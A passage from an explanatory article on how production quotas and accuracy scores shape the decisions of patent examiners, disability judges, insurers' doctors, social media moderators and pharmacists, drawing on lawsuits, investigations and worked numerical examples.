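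The main objection to giving examiners more time is that it would waste money. Frakes and Wasserman recount Mark Lemley's 2001 argument that, because so few patents are litigated or licensed, it makes more sense to leave the detailed examination of those few to the courts. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) included a similar complaint, that only an irrational person would expect perfection for $10,000 to $20,000. But relying on the courts does little for a company that pays a license fee on a doubtful patent because a lawsuit would cost more. In a 2023 proposal for The Hamilton Project, Frakes and Wasserman recommended more time for examiners, especially senior ones, along with higher examination fees and limits on repeat applications.

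### The patent office's new targets

The USPTO told the Senate that from October 2019 it gave more time to the examiners who had the least. In fiscal year 2021 it put more emphasis on quality in performance appraisals, but it never evaluated whether patents improved, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Examiners told the GAO that the USPTO still emphasized volume more than quality, and that this could make their work less thorough.

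On October 1, 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began requiring examiners to meet 100% of their production goal, up from 95% (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026, *What the Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) Examiner Performance Appraisal Plan (PAP) Means*). An examiner who was only just meeting the old standard loses about 5% of her time per application, a third to a half of what she would lose with a promotion. Examiners must also produce more to earn the maximum pay, according to Fox Rothschild's *USPTO Implements Change to Restrict Examiner Interviews*.

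The same plan limits the credit examiners get for interviews, where they discuss an application with the applicant's side. *Adapting To USPTO's Reduction Of Examiner Interview Time* (Wnuk, Hayim and Navar, 2025) gives the limit as one hour per round of examination, while Patently-O (2025), relying on conversations with examiners, gives it as one hour per case. Either way, further interviews take time without helping examiners meet their targets, so the multitask model predicts fewer of them.

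Robertson (2025) reported in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* that some examiners expect quality to slip. They also have less power to resist the targets because the government had removed their union rights the month before.

Applicants gain from faster decisions. In April 2026 the USPTO announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, its examiners had issued more first decisions so far that fiscal year than the office had received new applications. Its director, John Squires, said that cutting the wait by a week adds about $35,000 to a US company's value on average. But a count of first decisions doesn't show how many were right. Repeating Frakes and Wasserman's comparison with the European and Japanese patent offices would take years, because those offices have to reach their own decisions first.

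### Two failures from the mortgage crisis

Two scandals from the US mortgage crisis show that giving reviewers more time fixes some failures but not others. The first was "robo-signing". To repossess a home through the courts, a mortgage company typically files an affidavit in which an employee swears that she knows the facts of the borrower's debt. In 2010 the public learned that employees of several large mortgage companies had signed these affidavits in bulk without checking the files. Someone who signs 300 affidavits in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is too little time to find out which ones she should refuse, even if she is free to refuse them.

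The second scandal involved loans that reviewers had correctly rejected. Before investment banks bundled mortgages into securities, they hired outside firms such as Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans against the lenders' own guidelines. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported that banks waived many of the loans that failed and put them into securities anyway.

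The reviewers had already found and reported the problems, so slower reviews or better pay would not have stopped those loans. The banks had a procedure for waiving a rejection, but the bank that decided on the waiver also wanted the loans.

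## Case targets in benefits and insurance claims

Judges who decide disability claims for the US Social Security Administration have argued that, like patent examiners, they can approve a claim faster than they can reject one. In October 2007 the agency's chief administrative law judge gave each judge a goal of 500 to 700 "legally sufficient" decisions a year, to reduce a backlog of cases. At the time, 56% of the judges were deciding fewer than 500.

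The judges' union and three of the judges sued. They claimed that the agency enforced the goal through formal and informal discipline, which would make it a quota, and that the goal pushed judges towards awarding benefits. *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (Posner, 2015), the appeal court's ruling on the case, sets out the second argument. A judge has to write a denial that will survive an appeal to a federal court, but can write an award with less care because nobody can take it to court.

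### Whether the target raised the award rate

Suppose a judge works 1,840 hours a year (230 days of eight hours), and that an award takes her 3 hours and a denial 5. If she awards benefits in half her cases, she averages 4 hours per case and decides 460, which is 40 short of the goal. Without hurrying any case, she would have to award benefits in 66% of them to reach 500, and she could not reach 700 even by awarding every claim. Alternatively, she could reach 500 by keeping her award rate at half and spending about 20 minutes less on each case. The hours are invented, but whenever awards are quicker than denials, a judge can decide more cases by awarding benefits more often.

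Posner acknowledged evidence that the judges who decided the most cases also awarded benefits in a higher share of them. This supports the union less than it appears to, because generous judges would decide more cases even if the agency had no target. A judge who would have awarded benefits in 66% of her cases anyway decides 500 in the time her stricter colleague takes to decide 460. A better test would compare the same judges before and after the 2007 directive, much as Frakes and Wasserman followed patent examiners through their promotions.

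The union's president, Randall Frye, did little to help its case when he told the Associated Press that he had never awarded benefits just to clear a case faster and could not name a judge who had. A Courthouse News column mocked the remark. Few judges would admit to doing this, and a judge might not notice she was doing it if volume targets change how she sees claimants, as volume pay changed how the Indian loan officers saw applicants.

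### Why the judges lost

Federal law protects these judges from supervision by other agency staff when they conduct hearings. Posner held that this protection does not cover the incidental effects of a genuine production quota. He wrote that the argument against the quota would have had merit if the agency had set it because it wanted more awards. Nobody claimed that, and the agency was under pressure to pay out less because the disability trust fund was close to running out.

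Posner compared the judges to a worker who bones chickens on a production line. If the line speeds up, the worker leaves more bits of bone in the meat, but he can't complain that the company has interfered with his independence. Posner added that hiring more judges would give each of them more time per case and might increase denials, and nobody would call that interference. He accepted that a drastic enough change in working conditions, such as an order that no disability hearing last more than 15 minutes, could raise a constitutional problem.

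Kenneth Ripple, another judge on the panel, agreed that the suit had to fail but disagreed with Posner's reasoning. Under Posner's test, courts would have to decide whether officials had acted in good faith each time a judge complained. Ripple thought that Congress had left such complaints to the civil service system and to its own oversight. He added that officials could burden judges enough to damage their independence even where no court could remedy it.

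The ruling made the agency's motive decisive, so it did not settle the factual question. A mistaken award costs the trust fund the same amount whatever the agency intended.

### How Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches

Denial became the quick decision at Cigna, a large US health insurer. Ordinarily, a clerk enters a claim, a nurse screens it, and a medical director (a doctor employed by the insurer) reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica, which investigated the company with The Capitol Forum in 2023, that denying a claim this way can cost a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost Cigna less than denying the claim.

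Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who joined Cigna in 2010 to look for savings, led the team that changed this. They drew up a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. The company called the list PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to the company documents and former employees ProPublica relied on, the process worked as follows:

1. A computer compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis.
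2. If the list accepts that combination, Cigna pays the claim automatically.
3. If it doesn't, the computer marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs a whole batch of denials electronically, without opening the patients' files, and each patient gets a letter with the doctor's name on it.

One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 claims. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 100 doctors reviewing claims for six hours every working day. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more medical directors.

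Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. One director, Cheryl Dopke, had denied 121,000 claims in two months. ProPublica does not report any penalty for a low score, and the scorecard may have mattered less than the design of the process, because the doctors did not see patient records. Even with five minutes per claim, they would have had little to judge except the codes.

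Dopke's denials included a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose own physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed it. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid.

In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The rate for insurers in general may be much lower. Federal data cited by PBS News Hour show that only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021 were appealed. A doctor who wrongly denies a claim is therefore unlikely to hear about it. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people covered by the federal Medicare program, patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those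 appeals succeeded. ProPublica reported these figures, which the chair of a House committee had put to the company. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be read as the error rate for all refusals.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuits

Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a Cigna statement that the review takes place after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra when a claim is denied. Cigna also said that Medicare's administrators have long used similar reviews.

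Some of this is fair, since a denied bill is less serious than a denied operation and automatic payment helps the patients whose codes match. But ProPublica found that the Medicare system blocks claims with wrong codes and does not reject them on medical grounds. A 2014 company presentation also casts doubt on the claim that PxDx exists to speed up payment. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it.

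Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they approved or denied the claims in the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025, writing that Cigna's reading of the plans would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which conflicted with the plans' plain language.

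Drozd also considered a California law that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he concluded that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd has not found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

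Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims, and they had no evidence that it had. Drozd also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, Courthouse News reported. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

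Two plaintiffs remain. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs proposed to ask on October 29 for permission to represent a wider class of patients, and the trial date is November 30, 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Targets for agreeing with the computer

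UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict in managing care for Medicare Advantage patients in skilled nursing facilities, where many people recover after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that the program overrides doctors' decisions and that the company stopped paying for care too early, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

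The plaintiffs have asked for records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its staff, to find out whether staff had incentives to follow the program. Such incentives would penalize a reviewer for disagreeing with the program, even if she had enough time and was right. A quota discourages disagreement only because disagreeing usually takes longer, so it doesn't penalize a reviewer who can disagree quickly.

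Suppose a coordinator handles 100 patients, and the program predicts too short a stay for 10 of them. Her employer expects her to agree with the prediction in at least 95% of cases. She can then correct only five of the ten errors, however skilled she is. In general,

highest possible detection rate = (1 − required agreement) ÷ share of predictions that are wrong

whenever the predictions are wrong more often than the target allows her to disagree. Hiring more coordinators would not change this, although it would help with a speed target.

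An employer might instead require the average stay to match the average prediction. The coordinator could then give one patient ten extra days, but only by taking ten days from others. Either version also spoils the evidence about the program, because if staff send patients home on the predicted day to meet the target, the predictions will look accurate in the employer's records.

Employers have a reason to watch for disagreement, because two coordinators might keep similar patients for very different lengths of time, and unneeded days cost money. But an employer can ask a coordinator to explain an unusual stay, or check how often her decisions are upheld on appeal, without scoring her on how closely she follows the program.

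UnitedHealth disputes that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. When the plaintiffs asked who had developed the program, the company objected that the question rested on that "faulty premise". The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, deferred that dispute. It required the company to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-hospital care. It denied the plaintiffs' requests for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee and for the program's source code.

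The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that nH Predict contributed, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the program alone. The records of staff incentives should be better evidence.

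The surviving claims in the lawsuit are contract claims. UnitedHealth told patients in its coverage documents that physicians and clinical services staff would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise by using the program. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed on August 17, objects that the deadline for changes had passed more than a year earlier.

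### Which way the mistakes go

Social Security judges could decide a case fastest by awarding benefits, because only a denial had to withstand an appeal. Cigna's doctors were fastest when they denied a claim, because the computer had already prepared the denial and they only had to sign it. A rule that told reviewers to be stricter, or more generous, would help in one system and do harm in the other.

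Counting complaints would make the reviewers in both systems look more accurate than they are. A claimant who wrongly receives disability benefits has no reason to complain, since the trust fund bears the cost, and a patient who is wrongly billed a few hundred dollars may not think an appeal is worth the trouble.

An organization that needs a volume target could reduce the incentive to choose the faster decision by giving more credit for slower ones. If the judge in the earlier example earned 3 points for an award and 5 for a denial, she would score 1,840 points a year whether she awarded half her claims or all of them. The organization would have to set the points by timing careful work, since too many points for a denial would push judges towards denying claims. Adjusting the credit would not have helped at Cigna, where the doctors lacked the files as well as the time.

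### What the claims rules require

The rules on insurance claims mostly specify who must decide them. California law requires a licensed and competent clinician. The state's insurance regulations also require a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", and Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when evaluating a case. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying.

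None of these requirements sets a minimum review time or limits a doctor's caseload, unlike the federal rule on cervical screening, with its 100 slides and eight hours. If other judges follow Drozd's ruling, the California law will require more than a doctor's signature. But it is much easier to decide that 1.2 seconds is too short than whether 30 seconds would be enough, and an insurer can't tell from the ruling how many doctors it needs.

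A real review would also change which claims are worth denying. By Cigna's estimate, each denial of the nerve test would save it about $135 ($2.4 million divided by 17,800). If a real review costs a few hundred dollars, the company would lose money on each denial and do better to pay for the test, as it had before. Patients would get fewer unexpected bills. Employers and other policyholders would pay for more tests, including some that Muney would call unneeded or even harmful.

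## Speed and accuracy scores in content moderation

Cigna's monthly scorecard showed how fast its doctors cleared cases. Social media companies score their moderators on speed and also on accuracy, which ought to discourage careless decisions. Most posts go online before anyone checks them, so a moderator usually decides whether a post breaks the platform's rules and should come down. Leaving up a post that breaks the rules is a false approval, and removing one that doesn't is a false rejection.

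### One post through the queue

Suppose a Facebook user reports a video of a street fight with a caption in Amharic. A typical commercial process would handle it like this:

1. The user's report creates a ticket. Software that scans posts can also create one.
2. The system assigns the ticket to a moderator who reads Amharic and probably works for an outsourcing company.
3. The moderator watches the video, chooses the policy that applies (graphic violence, for example, or incitement) and removes the video or leaves it up.
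4. The system adds the time she took to her average handling time, which is her total time on tickets divided by the number of tickets.
5. An auditor rechecks a sample of her decisions. If the sample includes this video and the auditor disagrees with her, she gets an error.
6. Her accuracy score is the share of audited decisions that the auditor agreed with.

Mahlet Yilma Lemma began moderating Facebook posts in Nairobi in 2019 for the outsourcing company Sama. In an affidavit summarized in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), she said moderators had to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video, average 60 seconds or less per ticket, and handle 500 to 1,000 items a day. Another moderator in the case said they worked eight hours a day. Without breaks, that allows 58 seconds per item at 500 a day and 29 seconds at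 1,000, which is less than the 30 seconds of video they had to watch. Photos and text take less time, but a moderator who watched only the required 30 seconds of a ten-minute video would see a twentieth of it and miss a killing in the middle. Lemma is suing Meta, Facebook's owner, and the court has not yet ruled on whether her account is correct.

The best-documented accuracy targets date from 2019. In March, moderators at the outsourcing company Genpact in Hyderabad told Reuters that Facebook set their handling times, and one said they had to reach 98% accuracy "on massive targets" (The Hans India, 2019). SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019) reported that many moderators at Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, could not reach the same 98%. Outsource Accelerator called the 98% a contractual target, so Cognizant had its own reason to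 press its staff. Casey Newton reported for The Verge that Cognizant's moderators in Phoenix could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week. The outsourcing company Sutherland claims in its marketing to offer both 60% faster moderation and 98% accuracy.

### How an accuracy score rewards conformity

An accuracy score is meant to measure care, but it measures agreement with the auditor, who can also be wrong.

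Suppose a company audits all 1,000 of a moderator's decisions and expects her to match the auditor on 98% of them. The answer is obvious for 900 of the posts, but the auditor gets 30 of the other 100 wrong. If she decides every post correctly, she scores 97% and misses the target. A colleague who has learned to predict the auditor scores 100% on the same posts while making 30 mistakes. To reach the target and keep her job, the first moderator has to copy at least 10 of the auditor's mistakes.

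A moderator can dispute errors marked against her, but that takes time away from her tickets. An NYU Stern report on outsourced moderation found that disputes with quality-control reviewers used up time and attention and made the workplace more rancorous.

Small samples make accuracy scores partly a matter of luck. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week, a 98% target allows one error. A moderator who agrees with the auditor on 98% of posts in the long run will have two or more errors in about 26% of weeks. If a few errors can get her fired, she has reason to make the decision she expects the auditor to make.

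The companies have a good case for auditing. Facebook used more than 15,000 moderators, most of them employed by contractors, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's account of a 2022 investigation. Without a common standard, the decision on the street-fight video would depend on which moderator reviewed it. A user whose post is removed can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone else. Audits can reveal that a moderator has misunderstood a new policy or lets her politics affect her decisions. They also stop moderators from meeting a speed target by clicking at random.

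A company could score moderators consistently without treating the auditor as infallible. It could have a second auditor recheck disputed posts, correct the score when the moderator was right, and leave out posts on which the auditors disagree. It could also plant test posts with answers agreed in advance. These measures cost money and slow down scoring, but they would give moderators less reason to guess what one auditor will say.

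### What European reports disclose

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge moderation decisions through a platform's own complaints system. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This requirement applies only to complaints, so a platform can still automate the original decision. It also doesn't specify how many complaints one person may supervise.

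Article 42 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report how many people they assign to moderation for each official EU language, along with those people's qualifications, language skills, training and support. They must also report error indicators by language. The first reports in a standard format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The format includes a separate file on human resources, as in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026).

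Counting moderators by language helps identify languages with almost none, but it doesn't show how much time each post gets. Someone who reads Danish and Swedish might appear under both languages, and an English speaker might spend most of the day on American posts. Article 42 doesn't require platforms to report moderators' hours or how many posts each moderator handles.

In June 2023 Meta told AFP that its moderators worldwide handled more than two million posts a day, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. Divided among 15,000 moderators, that is about 133 posts each per day, or about 187 per working day if everyone works five days out of seven. Both are well below the 500 to 1,000 Lemma described. But this average can't confirm or refute her account, because the two Meta figures come from different years, the 15,000 may include people on leave, in training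 or doing other work, and the Nairobi office may have been unusually fast.

Appeals give some evidence about errors. Since the Act took effect, platforms have reversed about 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. As with the appeals against Cigna, the reversal rate is not the error rate for all decisions.

Users can also go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. According to Euronews (2026), the centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. These were also disputed cases, so the figure is compatible with a high internal accuracy score. An internal score can also be high when moderators and auditors misapply a policy in the same way, because their decisions still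 match.

The Act sets no minimum number of moderators. Article 35 lists moderation resources among what large platforms may have to adapt to reduce serious risks, which could support a case about understaffing. Weatherbed reports in *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU’s illegal content rules* that the Commission's preliminary decision against the two platforms concerns their handling of illegal content, moderation and transparency. That is not a finding that they have too few moderators, which would be hard to show without knowing how long each decision takes.

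### Replacing moderators with AI

In 2025, Meta gave roughly half of its human moderation requests to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. It plans to raise the share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. Layoffs have mainly affected outside contractors. People will still handle complex cases and will oversee, train and evaluate the models, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026).

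TikTok announced in July 2026 that it would cut about 300 jobs in Ireland while reorganizing its safety and moderation teams. More than 400 safety staff had left its London offices the year before. According to *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical* (Moise, 2026), the company also promised hundreds of new specialist jobs in Dublin. Its automated systems found and deleted about 97% of the content it removed between January and April 2026. That percentage doesn't measure how many of the removals were correct. Former TikTok moderators said the software mistook fingers held in the shape of a gun for a real gun, and stains on a wall for blood.

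Some job losses at former moderation contractors have a different cause. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Sama had already stopped moderating for Meta and was doing other work, such as labeling data for AI, according to the Associated Press article *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations. If people make 20 mistakes per 1,000 decisions, the models would make about 17. The improvement may be real, but Meta measured it in its own tests, and an average can hide poor results in less common languages. Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers learned to imitate their auditors, the models may have learned the auditors' mistakes. And if Meta grades the models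 against the auditors' answers, its tests won't count those mistakes.

Meta staff told the Guardian that the company's moderation systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that "skeleton teams" remain, some with half their former staff (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026 (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). The increase is weak evidence of more mistakes, because more people may have begun reporting takedowns to the group.

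In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter, but also reports that false positives more than doubled in late 2025. The 0.1% is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, most of which nobody would have considered removing. For 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. To judge the moderation system, a reader would need the share of removals that were wrong.

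### The same quota without the easy posts

When AI handles the easy posts, a moderator's speed and accuracy targets become harder to meet, even if they stay the same. Suppose that before the change, 80% of her posts are easy and take 30 seconds each, while 20% are hard and take three minutes. The auditor agrees with her on 99.5% of the easy posts and 92% of the hard ones. The table shows her results before and after the change.

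| Posts left for the moderator | Average handling time | Posts in eight hours | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 60 seconds | 480 | 98% |
| AI takes three-quarters of the easy posts | 105 seconds | 274 | 95.75% |
| AI takes all the easy posts | 180 seconds | 160 | 92% |

Suppose a moderator exactly meets a 60-second target and a 98% accuracy target. After an AI takes over the easy posts, she misses both, although she works just as well as before. If she hurries to get back to 60 seconds, she has a third of the time she needs for each hard post. Her employer should time the new mix of posts and reset both targets whenever the AI takes over more work. Otherwise the scores will also make moderators look worse than the AI that took their easy cases.

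Automation could still improve the job by sparing people some of the most distressing material. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, according to Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*.

### Insecure jobs and the Kenyan lawsuits

A moderator who thinks her targets are unreasonable has to complain to an employer that may fear losing its contract with the platform. Daniel Motaung, a moderator at Sama in Nairobi, alleges that the company fired him in 2019 while he was trying to start a union (Perrigo, *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, 2022). Sama accused him of putting its relationship with Facebook at "great risk". Employees said the company told other protesters to resign or get back to work (TechCabal, *Facebook under fire for poor treatment of African content moderators*, 2022). Sama denied that there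 had been a strike.

Motaung sued in 2022. In January 2023, Sama told its moderators that it was giving up content moderation, and 260 of them stood to lose their jobs. In the case that includes Lemma's affidavit, the moderators claim that the layoffs were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit. They also claim that Meta told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire anyone from Sama. Most of the moderators in that case were foreigners whose permission to stay in Kenya depended on their jobs.

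Sama said it was ending its moderation work to concentrate on labeling data. It has also said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it did not hire or fire the moderators, and that it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained support on site.

Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. It also lifted the orders that had kept them in their jobs and held that the labor court judge had "impermissibly and dangerously delved" into disputed facts, according to The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts*. The case was back before the labor court on October 19, 2026, and the allegations were still unproven, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). Another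 30 former moderators have sued, and one accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing anyone who did not conform, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

These cases mainly concern pay, trauma, dismissals and the right to organize. Even if the moderators win, the rulings may not show whether fear changed their decisions about posts. But a moderator who had watched Motaung lose his job would have had good reason not to complain about a 60-second limit. Complaining to Sama might not have helped her because, according to Lemma, Meta controlled the work standards and the number of moderators.

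## Pharmacist quotas and the laws against them

Unlike Facebook's moderators in Nairobi, American pharmacists have a professional regulator with power over their employers. Pharmacists and pharmacies need licenses, and a state board of pharmacy can suspend either. California and Ohio have used this system to restrict quotas and give pharmacists some control over their workload.

### What a pharmacist checks

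The Ohio Administrative Code's *Outpatient Pharmacies* chapter requires a pharmacy to record who carried out each main step in filling a prescription. An ordinary prescription goes through these steps:

1. A technician or pharmacist enters the prescription into the computer.
2. A pharmacist checks that the entry matches what the doctor ordered.
3. A pharmacist carries out a drug utilization review, comparing the new medicine with the patient's allergies, illnesses and other medicines.
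4. A pharmacist makes a final check that the right drug is going to the right patient.
5. The pharmacy offers the patient a consultation about the medicine.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, brings in a prescription for an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. The technician enters it correctly and puts the right tablets in the bottle. The pharmacist should catch the bleeding risk in the drug utilization review, but she then has to phone the doctor, who may take an hour to call back. If she rushes the review, she can miss the risk and approve a bottle that matches the doctor's order but harms the patient.

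Pharmacists do these checks between other jobs. In a comment to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy on the state's rules, one person described pharmacies where one pharmacist and one technician cover five phone lines, two drive-through lanes and two counters. Many pharmacies also give vaccinations, run tests and remind patients about refills.

A pharmacist who works alone for 12 hours and fills 250 prescriptions has 2.9 minutes for each, if she takes no breaks. If she also gives 30 vaccinations at six minutes each, those take three hours and leave her 2.2 minutes per prescription. The pharmacy's prescription count stays the same, so a manager looking at the totals would see the extra vaccinations but not the reduced time per prescription.

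Chains have set targets for some of this other work. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 362* (2021) quote a Los Angeles Times investigation, which reported that CVS expected workers to enroll at least 40% of patients in automatic prescription renewal. Workers who fell short could lose raises or bonuses. The newspaper found similar quotas at Target, Rite Aid and Walgreens.

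These targets can serve patients too. Someone whose prescription renews automatically is less likely to run out of blood pressure tablets, and someone with a sick child wants the medicine quickly. But enrollments are easy to count, whereas drug utilization review records show who did the review, not how carefully they did it. The multitask model predicts that pharmacists with an enrollment target will put less effort into the review.

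### Surveys and measured errors

California's legislators relied heavily on surveys when they banned quotas. In one they cited, 83% of pharmacists said performance metrics had contributed to dispensing errors. In another, by the California State Board of Pharmacy, about 85% said their workload was too high.

These are opinions. A pharmacist who remembers one such mistake in ten years counts the same toward the 83% as one who sees a mistake every week, so the figure doesn't show how many errors happened or how many fewer there would have been without metrics. Pharmacists who are angry about their workload may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

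Pharmacists know how they work under pressure, and the experiments with radiologists and cervical screeners make their account more believable. But those experiments can't show how many more drug interactions a pharmacist misses at 25 prescriptions an hour than at 15. To measure that, researchers would have to count errors at the same pharmacies under different workloads.

The bill's findings also state that pharmacists can find and correct prescription errors 89% of the time during consultations, but they don't describe the study behind this number. If it is right, pharmacists who speak to every patient let through 11 of every 100 bottles with errors that reach the counter. If a timer leads them to skip half the consultations, about 56 get through, even though there are no more filling mistakes than before.

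The evidence that chains neglected consultations is firmer. According to the bill, the state board told three district attorneys in 2011 that the three biggest chains were failing to provide the consultations the law required. All three chains paid large fines and came under permanent court orders to comply. Patients therefore missed a safety check, but the bill does not show that quotas were the reason.

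While promoting a later law, Assemblymember Matt Haney said that California pharmacies make "millions of errors a year" (Office of Assemblymember Matt Haney, 2023). That law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1286* (2023), or AB 1286, provides a way to test his claim by requiring community pharmacies to report every medication error within 14 days of discovering it. The reports are confidential, and the board can't discipline a pharmacy based on a report alone, which should make pharmacies more willing to file them.

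The law defines an error as a departure from the prescription without the prescriber's authorization, such as the wrong drug, dose or patient. The antibiotic for the warfarin patient would apparently not count, because the pharmacy supplied what the doctor prescribed. The reports also leave out mistakes that pharmacists correct before the patient gets the medicine, so they can't be used to calculate what share of errors the checks catch.

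The reports also cannot show whether California's quota ban reduced errors. The ban took effect in January 2022, before the reporting requirement, so there are no reports from before the ban for comparison. A rise in reported errors could also mean that pharmacies were reporting errors more honestly.

### California's ban on quotas, clause by clause

Senate Bill 362 created California's ban on pharmacist quotas, which is now *Business and Professions Code section 4113.7*. The ban applies only to chains with at least 75 stores in the state under the same ownership, as the law firm Quarles & Brady explains in *New Limitations on Chain Pharmacy Quotas in California*.

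Clause (a) prohibits these chains from setting a quota for work that requires a pharmacist's or technician's license. Clause (b) prohibits them from communicating an illegal quota to staff, whether through employees, contractors or anyone else.

Clause (c) defines a quota as a fixed number or formula against which the chain measures how many times an individual pharmacist or technician performs a task or provides a service. The definition covers prescriptions filled, services to patients, programs offered to patients, and revenue. A target of 20 vaccinations per pharmacist per shift is a quota, and so is a 40% enrollment target if the chain scores each pharmacist against it.

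The same clause leaves three kinds of measurement lawful:

- a store's revenue, if the chain doesn't calculate it from the work of individual pharmacists or technicians;
- evaluations of competence, performance or quality of care that don't use quotas;
- metrics that state or federal regulators require, again without quotas.

Clause (d) lets chains have policies for assessing how well staff care for patients, on the same condition. A chain could therefore recheck a sample of a pharmacist's prescriptions for missed drug interactions and discuss the results with her.

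The definition covers only individuals, so Quarles concludes that chains can arguably still set targets for a whole store. Suppose a chain wants 40 vaccinations a day from a store with one pharmacist on duty. The target is set for the store, but she has to give or supervise all 40. The board could argue that this is really an individual quota. That argument would be harder to make about a store where several pharmacists share the work.

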